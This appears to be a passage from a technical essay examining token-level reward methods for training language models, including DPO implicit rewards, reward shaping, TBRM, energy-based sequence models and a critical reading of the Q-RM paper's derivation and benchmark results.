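Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia that they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, somebody wondered whether to negotiate an entry-level job offer at the bottom of the salary range they had named in an interview. The researchers took a correct summary and added two errors, an offer of "250k" and a "management position". When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the errors stood out and the other tokens kept similar values to before. An invented "busted knee" also stood out in a summary of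 a post about running. The researchers describe the evidence as qualitative, and a few summaries with blatant factual errors don't show how often the scores would reveal a subtler mistake. Chen and colleagues object to these token rewards on other grounds and train a separate scorer instead.

The identity also explains why, during DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones, even as the gap between them widens. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own outputs equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence. This average is zero when training starts and must fall below zero once the policy differs from the reference model. In the two-token example, the four answers have an average reward of 1, but their average implicit reward is −0.24. Developers often prepare the reference model by training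 it on the preferred answers, so those are the answers whose average implicit reward has to fall. Implicit rewards are therefore informative only for comparing answers to the same prompt, and a negative one does not mean that an answer is bad.

### What preferences leave undetermined

Preferences between finished answers determine at most the differences between their total rewards. Any change to the rewards that preserves those differences cannot be detected from the data, however many labels people provide. The simplest such change adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Another moves reward between the tokens of an answer without changing the total.

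Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the second kind in 1999, in work on *reward shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Each state's $\Phi$ is added to the reward when the policy enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the optimal policy does not change. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 in the state after "a" and zero everywhere else. The first token of "aa" now earns 10 and the second earns −8, so the total is still 2. In "ab" the two tokens earn 10 and −10. The token rewards have changed, but every preference and probability is the same.

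Without the subtraction, adding 10 to both token rewards in the state after "a" would raise the totals of "aa" and "ab" to 12 and 10, and the policy would almost always start with "a". A term that depends only on the state can be added to that state's Q-values or logits without changing the policy, because the softmax removes it, but a term added to the rewards must also be subtracted elsewhere in the sequence.

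Rafailov and colleagues connect this freedom to the constant that can be added to all the logits in a state without affecting the model's text. Under the soft Bellman equation, a token's reward is its Q-value minus the value of the next state. Raising every logit in the state after token $a$ by 5 therefore lowers the reward of $a$ by $5\beta$ and raises the reward of each token that can follow by $5\beta$, which is a form of reward shaping.

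"From $r$ to $Q^*$" then proves two results about the token-level process. First, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one, so every language model is the optimal policy for some reward, though that reward may be erratic and useless. Second, any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. DPO therefore loses no generality by using only log-ratios. Among the token rewards that explain the same preferences, it selects the one that equals the optimal advantage.

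This selection is useful for credit assignment because a token that changes nothing scores zero, but it is a convention. If a person had given 1 point for a correct setup and 1 for a correct result, that split could not be inferred from preferences between finished answers, so DPO would not recover it.

### Training the logits as Q-values

If logits can be Q-values, developers can train them as Q-values directly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, do this for mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. A *Bellman residual* is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for a particular token. The classical method squares each gap and minimises the total, which requires a reward at every token. Yuan and colleagues instead add up the gaps along an answer and square the sum. The intermediate values cancel, as they did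 in the two-token example, and the loss for one answer can be written as

$$\Big(V_\theta(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $V_\theta(x)$ is the log-sum-exp of the model's logits at the first token. At the optimum the bracket is zero. With the even-handed reference model, for instance, "aa" gives 1.240 + 0.760 − 2 = 0.

The method, TBRM, needs only the final reward and one sampled answer per prompt. It doesn't use a value network, as PPO does, or compare a group of answers, as GRPO does. The level of the logits matters only at the first token, where it estimates how well the policy can do on the prompt. At later tokens the loss contains only log-probabilities, which don't depend on that level. The name "logits as Q-values" is therefore accurate at the first token, and at later tokens it holds up to the usual additive constant.

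Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems and tested them on six benchmarks. Averaging the accuracies they report gives:

| Method | Answers per training prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
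| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

On the larger model, TBRM with one answer per prompt used a third less graphics memory than PPO, and each training step took less time. Its lead in accuracy is about one percentage point and varies by benchmark. On the 2024 AIME competition, PPO's 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% and TBRM's scored 24.1%. The results suggest that training a policy to learn its own Q-values works about as well as training it with PPO or GRPO, at least in small models with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, but they don't test whether the individual token scores are any good.

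Earlier value-based methods usually added output layers to the language model to predict values. *Q-SFT*, a 2024 method for dialogue and control tasks, attributes this to the difference between value learning and next-token prediction, and notes that the added layers start from freshly initialised weights. The KL penalty makes these layers unnecessary. If the reward is zero everywhere, the best policy is the reference model, and its log-probabilities are already the correct Q-values, so training starts from a valid solution and only has to add the reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also fits a Q-function with a model's logits. Its task is finding paths through a graph, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step between unconnected points, so feedback arrives at individual steps.

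### Models that score whole sequences

The optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same form as the energy-based language models of Liu and colleagues, with the reward as the score. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, use this to convert between models that score whole sequences and *autoregressive* models, which write one token at a time. With $r$ for the token-level pieces of the sequence score and $q$ for the autoregressive model's logits, the conversions are

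$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_q(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=q(s,a)-V_q(s'),$$

where $V_q$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits in the next state and drops out when $a$ ends the answer. This is the soft Bellman equation once more, but Blondel and colleagues reach it from the chain rule of probability, without assuming that anybody is maximising a reward. The two models assign exactly the same probability to every sequence.

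Turning a sampler into a sequence scorer takes one subtraction per token, using logits the network has already produced, so the work grows linearly with the answer's length. Turning a scorer into a sampler requires a sum over all possible continuations, so the work grows exponentially with length. The sum was feasible in the two-token example only because there were four possible answers.

Reinforcement learning can be seen as a way to approximate the conversion of a scorer into a policy that can sample, which takes a lot of computation to do exactly. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, tried this on a task small enough to check the result. Their data were random strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a fixed pattern, such as 1011100111001. They first trained a small autoregressive model on these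 strings. They then built a scorer by multiplying that model's probability by a factor that depended on whether the finished string contained the pattern, and on several other features of little or no relevance. Finally, they trained a new autoregressive policy to match the scorer's distribution, using a variant of REINFORCE that weights each sampled string by its score divided by the probability of drawing it.

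With 500 training strings, the final policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original model. With 20,000 strings, it did so only 1.03 times as often, because the original model had by then learned the pattern from the data. The scorer had an unfair advantage, since the researchers had specified which pattern it should look for. Still, the experiment shows that a property can take one line of code to check in a finished string but thousands of examples to learn token by token, and that training can transfer such a property from a scorer to a sampler.

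*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as one that learns the intractable sum over continuations directly and gives up the explicit score for the whole sequence. Researchers disagree about whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that the objective is short-sighted and causes planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that its exact minimum contains the full look-ahead term $V_q$, so the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. Their experiment supports the claim about the minimum. A sequence scorer and an autoregressive model, both trained on synthetic data, had similar losses throughout training and reached the same loss. But they kept the vocabulary and the sequences tiny so that they could compute the normaliser exactly, so the experiment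 doesn't test the conditions in which planning is hard.

*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses the spare constant in the logits to define an energy function inside an ordinary autoregressive network, and reports improvements on two language tasks and one image task.

### Where the identity breaks down

The identity between log-probabilities and advantages is exact for an optimal policy, but real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy must raise the odds of the correct answer by a factor of $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, compared with the reference model. A training run that raised them by a factor of a million would look very successful, yet the implicit rewards of the two answers would differ by less than 0.03. The correct answer would still score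 higher, but the size of the gap would reflect how long training lasted. Answers that training barely affected might be ranked in the wrong order. A policy that stops short of the optimum is still optimal for some reward, as every policy is, but that reward differs from the one the developers supplied.

The data also have to cover the alternatives. Suppose people compared only "aa" with "ab", and preferred the first in 88% of cases, as a reward gap of 2 implies. Both answers start with "a", so the probability of that first token cancels from the DPO loss. A policy that opens with "a" 1% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time can fit the labels equally well. With a reference model that gives both first tokens equal probability, the implicit reward of an opening "a" would be −3.9 under the first policy and +0.7 under the second. Real preference datasets contain only a few of the possible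 answers to each prompt, and the policy's probabilities for the rest depend on how the network generalises. The guarantee that Yuan and colleagues prove for TBRM includes a similar condition. It holds for answers from any source, but it weakens as the training answers become less representative of the states that the candidate policies would visit. In their main experiments the answers came from the model being trained, which makes coverage easier.

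Finally, the network must be able to represent the optimal Q-function. Yuan and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights represents it exactly. Blondel and colleagues prove that a suitable transformer exists for any desired accuracy, although its internal vectors may have to grow with the vocabulary. They also show that the KL divergence between the two models is at most twice the maximum answer length times the largest error in any logit. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, this bound is 20, which would allow the two distributions to differ greatly.

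A separate scorer has an easier task here. In the two-token example, a scorer of finished answers has to learn the numbers 2, 0, 1 and 1, and it can read the whole answer in both directions before producing a score. The sampler has to produce 2.127 and 1.693 (or any pair with the same difference) before it has generated any tokens, and each of those numbers combines the scores of every possible ending. Blondel and colleagues describe this as a double burden on the logits, which must account for the current token and all its possible futures using only the text so far. They leave open how much harder this makes the logits to learn than a score for the finished answer.

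## Training a separate token scorer from preferences

Chen and colleagues train a separate scorer because they distrust the token rewards of DPO-RM, which come from comparing a DPO-trained policy with its reference model. They argue that a suboptimal policy can assign high probability to a bad token. They also argue that the reference model adds computation and uncertainty, and can produce outlier rewards.

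Their main illustration is a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. DPO-RM gives large rewards to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, and does not pick out important sums of money such as 7 and 133 dollars. Q-RM gives a high score to the correct "0.05" and a low score to the incorrect 135 dollars. The paper prints nine more comparisons from GSM8K. Rafailov and colleagues showed examples where the same kind of implicit reward did pick out errors, so individual answers can illustrate either view.

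### Probable tokens and the log-ratio

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference model's, so a token with a high probability does not necessarily get a high reward. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9. If the trained policy also gives it 0.9, the reward is zero. If training has lowered the probability to 0.8, the reward is $-0.12\beta$. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05 gets $+1.61\beta$, although the policy will rarely write it.

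Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, a token's implicit reward also has an upper limit of $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$. This limit is $0.105\beta$ for a token to which the reference model gave a probability of 0.9. Confident mistakes inherited from the reference model therefore cannot receive high rewards.

The ceiling applies to correct tokens too. If the reference model gives "17" a probability of 0.99 after "12 + 5 =", the implicit reward of "17" is at most $0.01\beta$. This may partly explain why DPO-RM seems to give little reward to correct amounts. In theory a value near zero is right for such a token, because the implicit reward measures an advantage over what the reference model would have written.

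The objection is stronger when training itself raises the wrong probabilities. DPO's loss depends only on the log-ratio of each complete answer. If two answers have the same number of line breaks, and training raises the log-ratio of every line break by the same amount, the difference between the answers' log-ratios doesn't change, so the loss doesn't correct the increase.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to training on whole answers and then using the scores of individual tokens, because many ways of dividing the credit fit the same labels. Three of them also wrote the Q-RM paper, but they now say that the log-ratio is not intrinsically unsuitable as a reward. They keep it and train it on every partial answer, using the final outcome as the label. Their criticism of training on whole answers also applies to Q-RM, whose loss combines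 all the token scores of an answer into one number.

### The cost of a reference model, and of doing without one

The complaint about the reference model is easier to support. DPO-RM has to run two networks over every answer it scores, and the log of the ratio between their probabilities can be large when the reference probability is tiny. A token whose probability rises from one in a million under the reference model to one in a thousand under the trained model gets $6.9\beta$, although neither model is likely to generate it.

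Gao and colleagues compared two references in a system that keeps retraining its reward model during reinforcement learning: the policy from before reinforcement learning, which stays fixed, and the policy that generated the current batch of answers. Using the more recent policy raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.2% to 16.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 3.8% to 4.8% for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They attribute the gain to lower variance, since the policy becomes less like a fixed reference as it trains. The choice of reference therefore matters, though they updated the reference rather than removing it.

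Removing the reference model also discards information, because the model supplies a standard of ordinary text against which the log-ratio measures departures. Chen and colleagues derive Q-RM from the plain entropy bonus, which has no such standard and initially treats every token in the vocabulary alike. The scorer would have to learn that nonsense is bad from preference data, but both answers in a typical pair come from competent language models and contain little nonsense. However, a scorer built from a pretrained model may start with this information, and the policy in reinforcement learning also starts out producing fluent text.

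### From preferences to a loss on logits

The derivation of Q-RM starts from the Bradley–Terry model with token rewards averaged over each answer. For a preferred answer $\tau^w$ of $N$ tokens and a rejected answer $\tau^l$ of $M$ tokens,

$$P(\tau^w\succ\tau^l)=\sigma\Big(\frac1N\sum_t r(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\frac1M\sum_t r(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big).$$

Chen and colleagues then apply the maximum-entropy identity to the optimal discriminative policy $\phi^*$ and combine it with the Bellman equation. For a token $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, this gives

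$$r(s,a)=V^*(s)-V^*(s')+\beta\log\phi^*(s,a).$$

As in the derivation of DPO, only the value at the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, is left when they add up an answer's rewards. It cancels in DPO's loss, but here they divide it by $N$ in one answer and by $M$ in the other, so a remainder survives unless the lengths are equal. The expression inside the sigmoid becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_t\log\phi^*(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_t\log\phi^*(s_t^l,a_t^l)-\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{N-M}{NM}V^*(s_0).$$

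Everything up to this point is exact. A developer could train on this expression directly, and the result would closely resemble SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities with a fixed margin. Chen and colleagues want to avoid the normaliser inside $\log\phi^*$, so they split it into the largest logit and a remainder:

$$\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t)=Z(s_t,a_t)-z_t-u_t,$$

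$$z_t=\max_a Z(s_t,a),\qquad u_t=\log\sum_a\exp\big(Z(s_t,a)-z_t\big).$$

They first remove the remainder $u_t$. Their Proposition 3.2 proves that it lies between zero and the entropy of $\phi^*$ in that state. It is at least zero because the largest logit alone contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum, and at most the entropy because the entropy equals $u_t$ plus the average amount by which the logits fall short of the largest one. The average remainders of two answers therefore differ by at most the larger of the two average entropies.

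The bound helps only if the entropy is small, and Chen and colleagues assume it is close to zero. To support this, they measured Llama-2-70B-Chat on answers from their GSM8K training data and found a mean entropy per answer of 0.078, with a variance of 0.001. They multiply the logits by $\beta=0.2$, so at that entropy the remainder would change the expression inside the sigmoid by at most 0.016, which is negligible if a trained scorer is about as certain as a chat model. But they measured this before any scorer training, and on a different model from the Llama-3-70B-Instruct used in their main experiments.

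The last approximation concerns the largest logits. The expression still contains $\beta$ times the difference between the answers' average $z_t$, along with $\delta$. Chen and colleagues replace both with one constant, $\gamma$, for all pairs. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Big[\frac1N\sum_t Z(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\frac1M\sum_t Z(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big]-\gamma\right).$$

They acknowledge that the replaced quantity varies from pair to pair and plot its variation in the largest logits of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They call it slight and report that a fixed value of 2 gave stable results across tasks.

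But the constant $\gamma$ does not behave like $\delta$, which it replaces. If the preferred and rejected answers swap places, the difference between their largest logits changes sign, and so does $\delta$, while $\gamma$ stays at 2. For two answers with equal average scores, the formula gives each a 12% chance of being the preferred one, so the two probabilities add up to 24% rather than 100%. With $\beta=0.2$, the preferred answer's average score must be 10 points higher for the predicted probability to reach 50%.

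In practice, $\gamma$ is a margin that increases the difference between the two answers' rewards while preserving their order. For example, if people prefer one answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, minimising the loss with $\gamma=2$ would produce a difference of 2.56.

### The dropped normaliser in the two-token example

The name Q-RM implies that the loss produces Q-values. The two-token example is a convenient test of this because all its Q-values are known. Chen and colleagues do not make this check, which is calculated here from their equations.

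Suppose the answers "aa", "ab" and "ba" earn rewards of 2, 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the scores $Z$ equal the optimal Q-values $Q^*$. The two tokens of "aa" then score 2.127 and 2, averaging 2.063, and those of "ba" score 1.693 and 1, averaging 1.347. These averages differ by 0.717, but the answers' rewards averaged over the two tokens differ by only 0.5.

| Scores inserted into the loss | "aa" over "ba" | "aa" over "ab" | "ba" over "ab" |
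|---|---|---|---|
| Correct difference | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Q-values, $\beta=1$ | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.283 |
| Q-values, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Log-probabilities, $\beta=1$ | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Token rewards | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With $\beta=1$, the errors are +0.217, 0 and −0.217. No single $\gamma$ can remove them, because subtracting a constant shifts all three differences by the same amount.

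The errors have a simple source. A Q-value is the token's own reward plus the value of the next state, so averaging the Q-values along an answer of $T$ tokens gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}Q^*(s_t,a_t)=\frac{R(x,y)}{T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V^*(s_t).$$

The last term counts the value of every state the answer passes through after the prompt. It is half of 2.127 for "aa" and "ab", and half of 1.693 for "ba". These values cancel when the normaliser is included.

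The example has far more entropy than a chat model does, but lowering the entropy makes the errors larger. When $\beta$ is lowered to 0.1, the optimal policy writes "aa" more than 99.9% of the time, and the errors grow to 0.465. Low entropy makes the logarithm of the normaliser equal to the largest logit, but it doesn't justify dropping that logit, as the derivation does. As $\beta$ approaches zero, "ba" and "ab" both have an average Q-value of 1, although "ba" earns 1 and "ab" earns nothing. In "ab", the high Q-value of the good opening offsets the low Q-value of the mistake that follows.

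Log-probabilities fit all three preferences exactly, and so do token rewards of 0 for the first token and the whole reward for the second. Token rewards fit because dropping the normaliser leads back to the Bradley–Terry model the derivation started from, in which the scores are rewards of individual tokens, not Q-values. If $\gamma$ is zero, the final formula is the starting formula with $\beta Z$ in place of $r$.

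### Scores that rise with the state

Removing the normaliser also makes the scores depend on the overall level of the logits. Suppose the logits start as the log-probabilities from the table, which fit the preferences, and we add 2 to both logits in the state after "a". The probabilities in $\phi$ stay the same, but the average score of "aa" rises by 1, so its lead over "ba" grows from 0.5 to 1.5. With $\gamma=0$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.47 to 0.20 whenever "aa" is preferred.

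Training can therefore lower the loss by raising all the scores in states that good answers visit, including the scores of bad tokens. In the pair "aa" and "ab", both answers pass through the same state, so the change cancels. This limits the problem only a little, because long answers usually diverge after a few words and then share no further states. For most of their length, training could separate them by the overall level of the scores in each state, without ranking the alternatives in any state.

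True Q-values are higher when an answer is on track, so a level that rises with the chance of success can be correct. But the loss doesn't distinguish a higher chance of success from anything else that tends to accompany correct answers. This is a practical concern because Chen and colleagues collected their training answers from nine Llama and Qwen models of between 7 and 72 billion parameters, with 108 answers for each mathematics question. They paired answers that reached a correct result with answers that did not, keeping 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH, a harder collection. If the stronger models supplied more of the correct answers, those models' phrasing and layout would also predict the label.

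But training won't necessarily produce such scores. A network shares its weights across thousands of questions, and recognising that "12 + 5 = 16" is wrong may be easier than finding a stylistic clue that works for all of them. The loss doesn't determine which of these the network learns. Chen and colleagues list dependence on a strong starting model as a limitation of Q-RM and recommend larger models for token-level scoring. The recommendation makes sense if much of the knowledge of which token deserves the credit has to come from pretraining.

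### What Proposition 3.4 proves

The case for treating the logits as Q-values rests on Proposition 3.4. With the factor $\beta$ restored, which the proof omits for simplicity, it states that

$$Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\phi^*(s,a')Q^*(s,a')=\beta\Big(Z^*(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\phi^*(s,a')Z^*(s,a')\Big).$$

The logits of an optimal policy, multiplied by $\beta$, differ from the Q-values only by a constant that is the same for every token in a given state. This follows almost directly from the definition of the softmax. Subtracting the averages removes the constant, so each token's Q-value and scaled logit differ from their respective averages by the same amount.

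In the state after "a", the Q-values are 2 and 0, and the policy chooses the first token with probability 0.881. The average Q-value under the policy is 1.762, so the deviations from it are +0.238 and −1.762. Logits of 7 and 5 have the same deviations. With $\beta=0.2$, a difference of 1 between two Q-values corresponds to a difference of 5 between their logits.

The proposition is correct, but it is about the logits of $\phi^*$. It holds equally for a generative policy that has reached the same optimum, so it is no reason to prefer a separate scorer. It also doesn't prove that training on the simplified loss finds those logits. The token rewards in the table fit the preferences perfectly but violate the proposition at the first choice, where both tokens have a score of zero although their Q-values are 2.127 and 1.693.

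### The output layer

Chen and colleagues initialise Q-RM from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and train it for one pass through the pairs, using low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network. They chose $\beta$ from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and $\gamma$ from 1, 2 and 5. The layer that produces $Z$ determines the initial scores, but the paper does not specify this layer.

If Q-RM keeps the language model's vocabulary-sized output, its initial scores are raw logits, which rank the tokens in each state by how likely the model is to write them. The objection that probable tokens need not be good ones would then apply more directly to an untrained Q-RM than to DPO-RM, whose rewards start at zero for every token. Training would have to correct any errors in that ranking.

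If a new layer returns one number instead, the scores don't start from generation probabilities, but $\phi$ is then purely theoretical because the model wouldn't compute the alternatives' logits. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes replacing the token-prediction layer in this way as the usual design for explicit reward models. Gao and colleagues likewise define explicit reward models by an additional output layer, and they count Q-RM among them. This is indirect evidence that Q-RM outputs a single number, although the measurements on the starting models fit a vocabulary-sized output. Readers can check which it uses in the code that Chen and colleagues released as homzer/Q-RM.

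### How PPO and REINFORCE use the scores

After standardising the scores over a batch of 3,072 answers, Chen and colleagues use each one in REINFORCE as the complete return from that token onwards. For PPO they compute

$$A_t=Z_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t)-\beta_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)-V_\psi(s_t),$$

where $V_\psi$ is the value network and $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point in that state. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.01 and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the scorer's loss.

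Neither formula adds up the scores of later tokens. PPO normally does this through generalised advantage estimation, which combines later rewards and value estimates with decreasing weights. Chen and colleagues can leave that step out if $Z$ is a Q-value, because a Q-value already includes expected future rewards. If $Z$ is closer to a token reward, leaving it out means early tokens lose the credit they should get for the later rewards they lead to.

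In the two-token example, if the scores are log-probabilities, opening with "a" scores 0.434 more than opening with "b". This is also the difference between their Q-values, so the policy learns the better opening. If the scores are token rewards instead, both openings score zero, and on average the policy gets no signal about the first token. Both sets of scores have the same preference loss, so we cannot tell from a low loss on held-out pairs whether a scorer is suitable for training a policy in this way.

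Chen and colleagues warn that their value network's estimates can be inaccurate. By their theory, the network should learn the average score over all tokens, weighted by $\phi^*$. Computing that average takes a lot of computation, so they train the network on the score of the one token that the policy sampled. Over many samples, the network learns the average under the policy being trained instead of the average under $\phi^*$. The harm is limited because an inaccurate baseline mainly adds noise.

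Their other warning, about using relative scores as absolute returns, is more serious for REINFORCE, which has no value network to correct for scores that are high for every action in a promising state. The resulting errors average out over many samples from the same state, but in a long answer the policy may never visit the same state twice.

As the pseudocode defines it, the KL penalty in the PPO formula also acts as a baseline, so on average it wouldn't hold the policy near its starting point. The penalty compares whole distributions, which makes it the same for every token in a state, and no later penalty is passed back to earlier tokens. PPO implementations for language models commonly use the log-ratio of the sampled token instead, which differs between tokens, and the pseudocode may be shorthand for that.

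## What happened when policies were trained on separate token scores

Chen and colleagues tested Q-RM by training small language models on its scores and counting how many problems those models then solved. For mathematics, they trained Q-RM on the GSM8K and MATH pairs and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. The rival reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter model and used the same training data, so Q-RM had no advantage in size or data.

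The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of test problems that the policy solves with a single sampled answer. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 63.08% on GSM8K and 27.57% on MATH, an average of 45.33%.

| Reward model | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, MATH | PPO, average | REINFORCE, GSM8K | REINFORCE, MATH | REINFORCE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 66.26 | 27.22 | 46.74 | 67.55 | 29.60 | 48.58 |
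| DPO-RM | 68.67 | 27.39 | 48.03 | 68.54 | 26.55 | 47.55 |
| PGG-RM | 66.11 | 30.94 | 48.53 | 64.97 | 29.19 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 52.59 | 72.10 | 34.45 | 53.28 |

Q-RM produced the best policy on both benchmarks with both algorithms. Its average lead over DPO-RM was 4.56 points with PPO and 5.73 with REINFORCE. DPO-RM improved the policy on GSM8K but left it slightly below the supervised baseline on MATH, which is consistent with the criticism that log-ratios make poor token rewards. Two other token-level rewards did no better, with averages from 45.8% to 47.0%. One spreads an outcome reward over the tokens according to attention weights, and the other is a log-ratio trained on correct and incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues give no error margins for the mathematics results.

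### How strong the rivals were

The 5.85-point lead over the outcome model under PPO probably overstates the benefit of token scores. Chen and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 for their PPO runs, while most work on language models uses 1. Q-RM's advantage formula has no discount factor, so this choice affects only the rewards it was compared with. It would hurt the outcome model most, because that model gives its only reward at the end of the answer. At 0.9 per token, a token 50 positions before the end gets about half a percent of that reward, and the opening of a long solution gets almost none.

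The outcome model did much better with algorithms designed for one reward per answer. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. With the outcome model and four answers per prompt, RLOO reached 50.25% and GRPO reached 49.32%. Q-RM's lead over RLOO is smaller, at 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE, although the Q-RM runs sampled only one answer per prompt.

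In all these runs, the outcome reward came from a trained model. For mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer instead, as in the TBRM experiments. Chen and colleagues do not compare Q-RM with reinforcement learning that uses this kind of check as the reward.

Q-RM's advantage was larger when the policy had several attempts. With 16 samples per MATH problem, the supervised baseline produced at least one correct answer for 55.48% of problems. RLOO lowered that figure to 47.44% and GRPO to 51.12%, although both improved accuracy on the first attempt. PPO with Q-RM raised it to 64.19%, but PPO with PGG-RM reached 62.65%, so most of this gain does not depend on anything specific to Q-RM.

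### The closest comparison

PGG-RM comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. They trained a network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, so that the rewards, combined into one number per answer, ranked the answers in the preferred order. Chen and colleagues used the version that averages the rewards. Q-RM's loss also compares average token scores, and differs mainly in using unbounded scores and adding a fixed margin.

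The way REINFORCE uses Q-RM's scores also has a precedent. Yang and colleagues weighted each token's gradient by that token's own reward, without adding the rewards of later tokens. They argued that high rewards throughout an answer imply a good answer. Chen and colleagues instead justify the weighting by interpreting the scores as Q-values.

Comparing Q-RM with PGG-RM is therefore the best available test of what Q-RM adds to an averaged token score. The gap is 4.1 points under PPO and 6.2 under REINFORCE, a large difference for such similar losses. Chen and colleagues report no run that removes Q-RM's margin or adds one to PGG-RM, so the cause is unknown. The bounds may matter, because training can hardly move a token's reward further once it is close to 0 or 1, while an unbounded score can make a decisive token stand out.

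Yang and colleagues also compared averaging with other ways of combining token rewards. When they trained a small model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, averaging gave a ROUGE-1 score (a measure of word overlap with a reference summary) of 40.94. A soft minimum, which stresses the worst tokens, gave 40.78, summing gave 40.70, and a soft maximum gave 39.98. For five-token prompts that steer a classifier, the soft maximum was slightly ahead on two of three datasets, perhaps because a single keyword can make such a prompt work. A soft minimum might suit mathematical solutions better than an average, since one wrong step can ruin a solution, but neither team tried one there.

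Their results support token-level rewards more generally. When they used the same preferences to learn one reward per answer, the method lost most of its advantage over earlier ones. In a January 2025 update, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using PPO with each type of reward. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scored 49.3 with token-level rewards and 36.6 with one reward per answer. They still moved to rewards for meaningful segments of text in their follow-up work, because they considered single tokens too fine a unit.

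### Beyond mathematics

Q-RM's lead is less clear on the other tasks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge, here GPT-4 Turbo, prefers a policy's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model. Under PPO, the policy trained with PGG-RM won 28.93% of comparisons and the one trained with Q-RM won 27.24%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. After a correction for answer length, the win rates were 26.46% and 26.05%, with standard errors below 0.1 points, so PGG-RM's small lead is less likely to be chance. REINFORCE with Q-RM had the highest win rate, 29.34%, or 27.07% after the length correction.

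Chen and colleagues tested reading comprehension on QA-Feedback, where three existing reward models rate answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Under REINFORCE, the policy scored 0.691 for factuality with DPO-RM and 0.681 with Q-RM. SimPO, the DPO variant with no reference model, scored 0.695.

Averaged over the three ratings, Q-RM scored 0.596 under PPO and 0.592 under REINFORCE. The next best was the outcome model under REINFORCE, at 0.581. The reported standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07, several times Q-RM's lead. The table is therefore weak evidence that Q-RM's policies answer these questions better. The clear evidence for Q-RM comes from mathematics.

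### Twelve times faster, and equal sizes

According to the abstract, training converges 12 times faster with Q-RM than with an outcome model on GSM8K, and 11 times faster than with a step-level process model on MATH. Both figures measure sample efficiency. On GSM8K, PPO with Q-RM needed about a twelfth as many training samples to match the accuracy of PPO with the outcome model. The figures exclude computing time and the work of collecting the pairs and training the scorer, though the outcome model also required that work.

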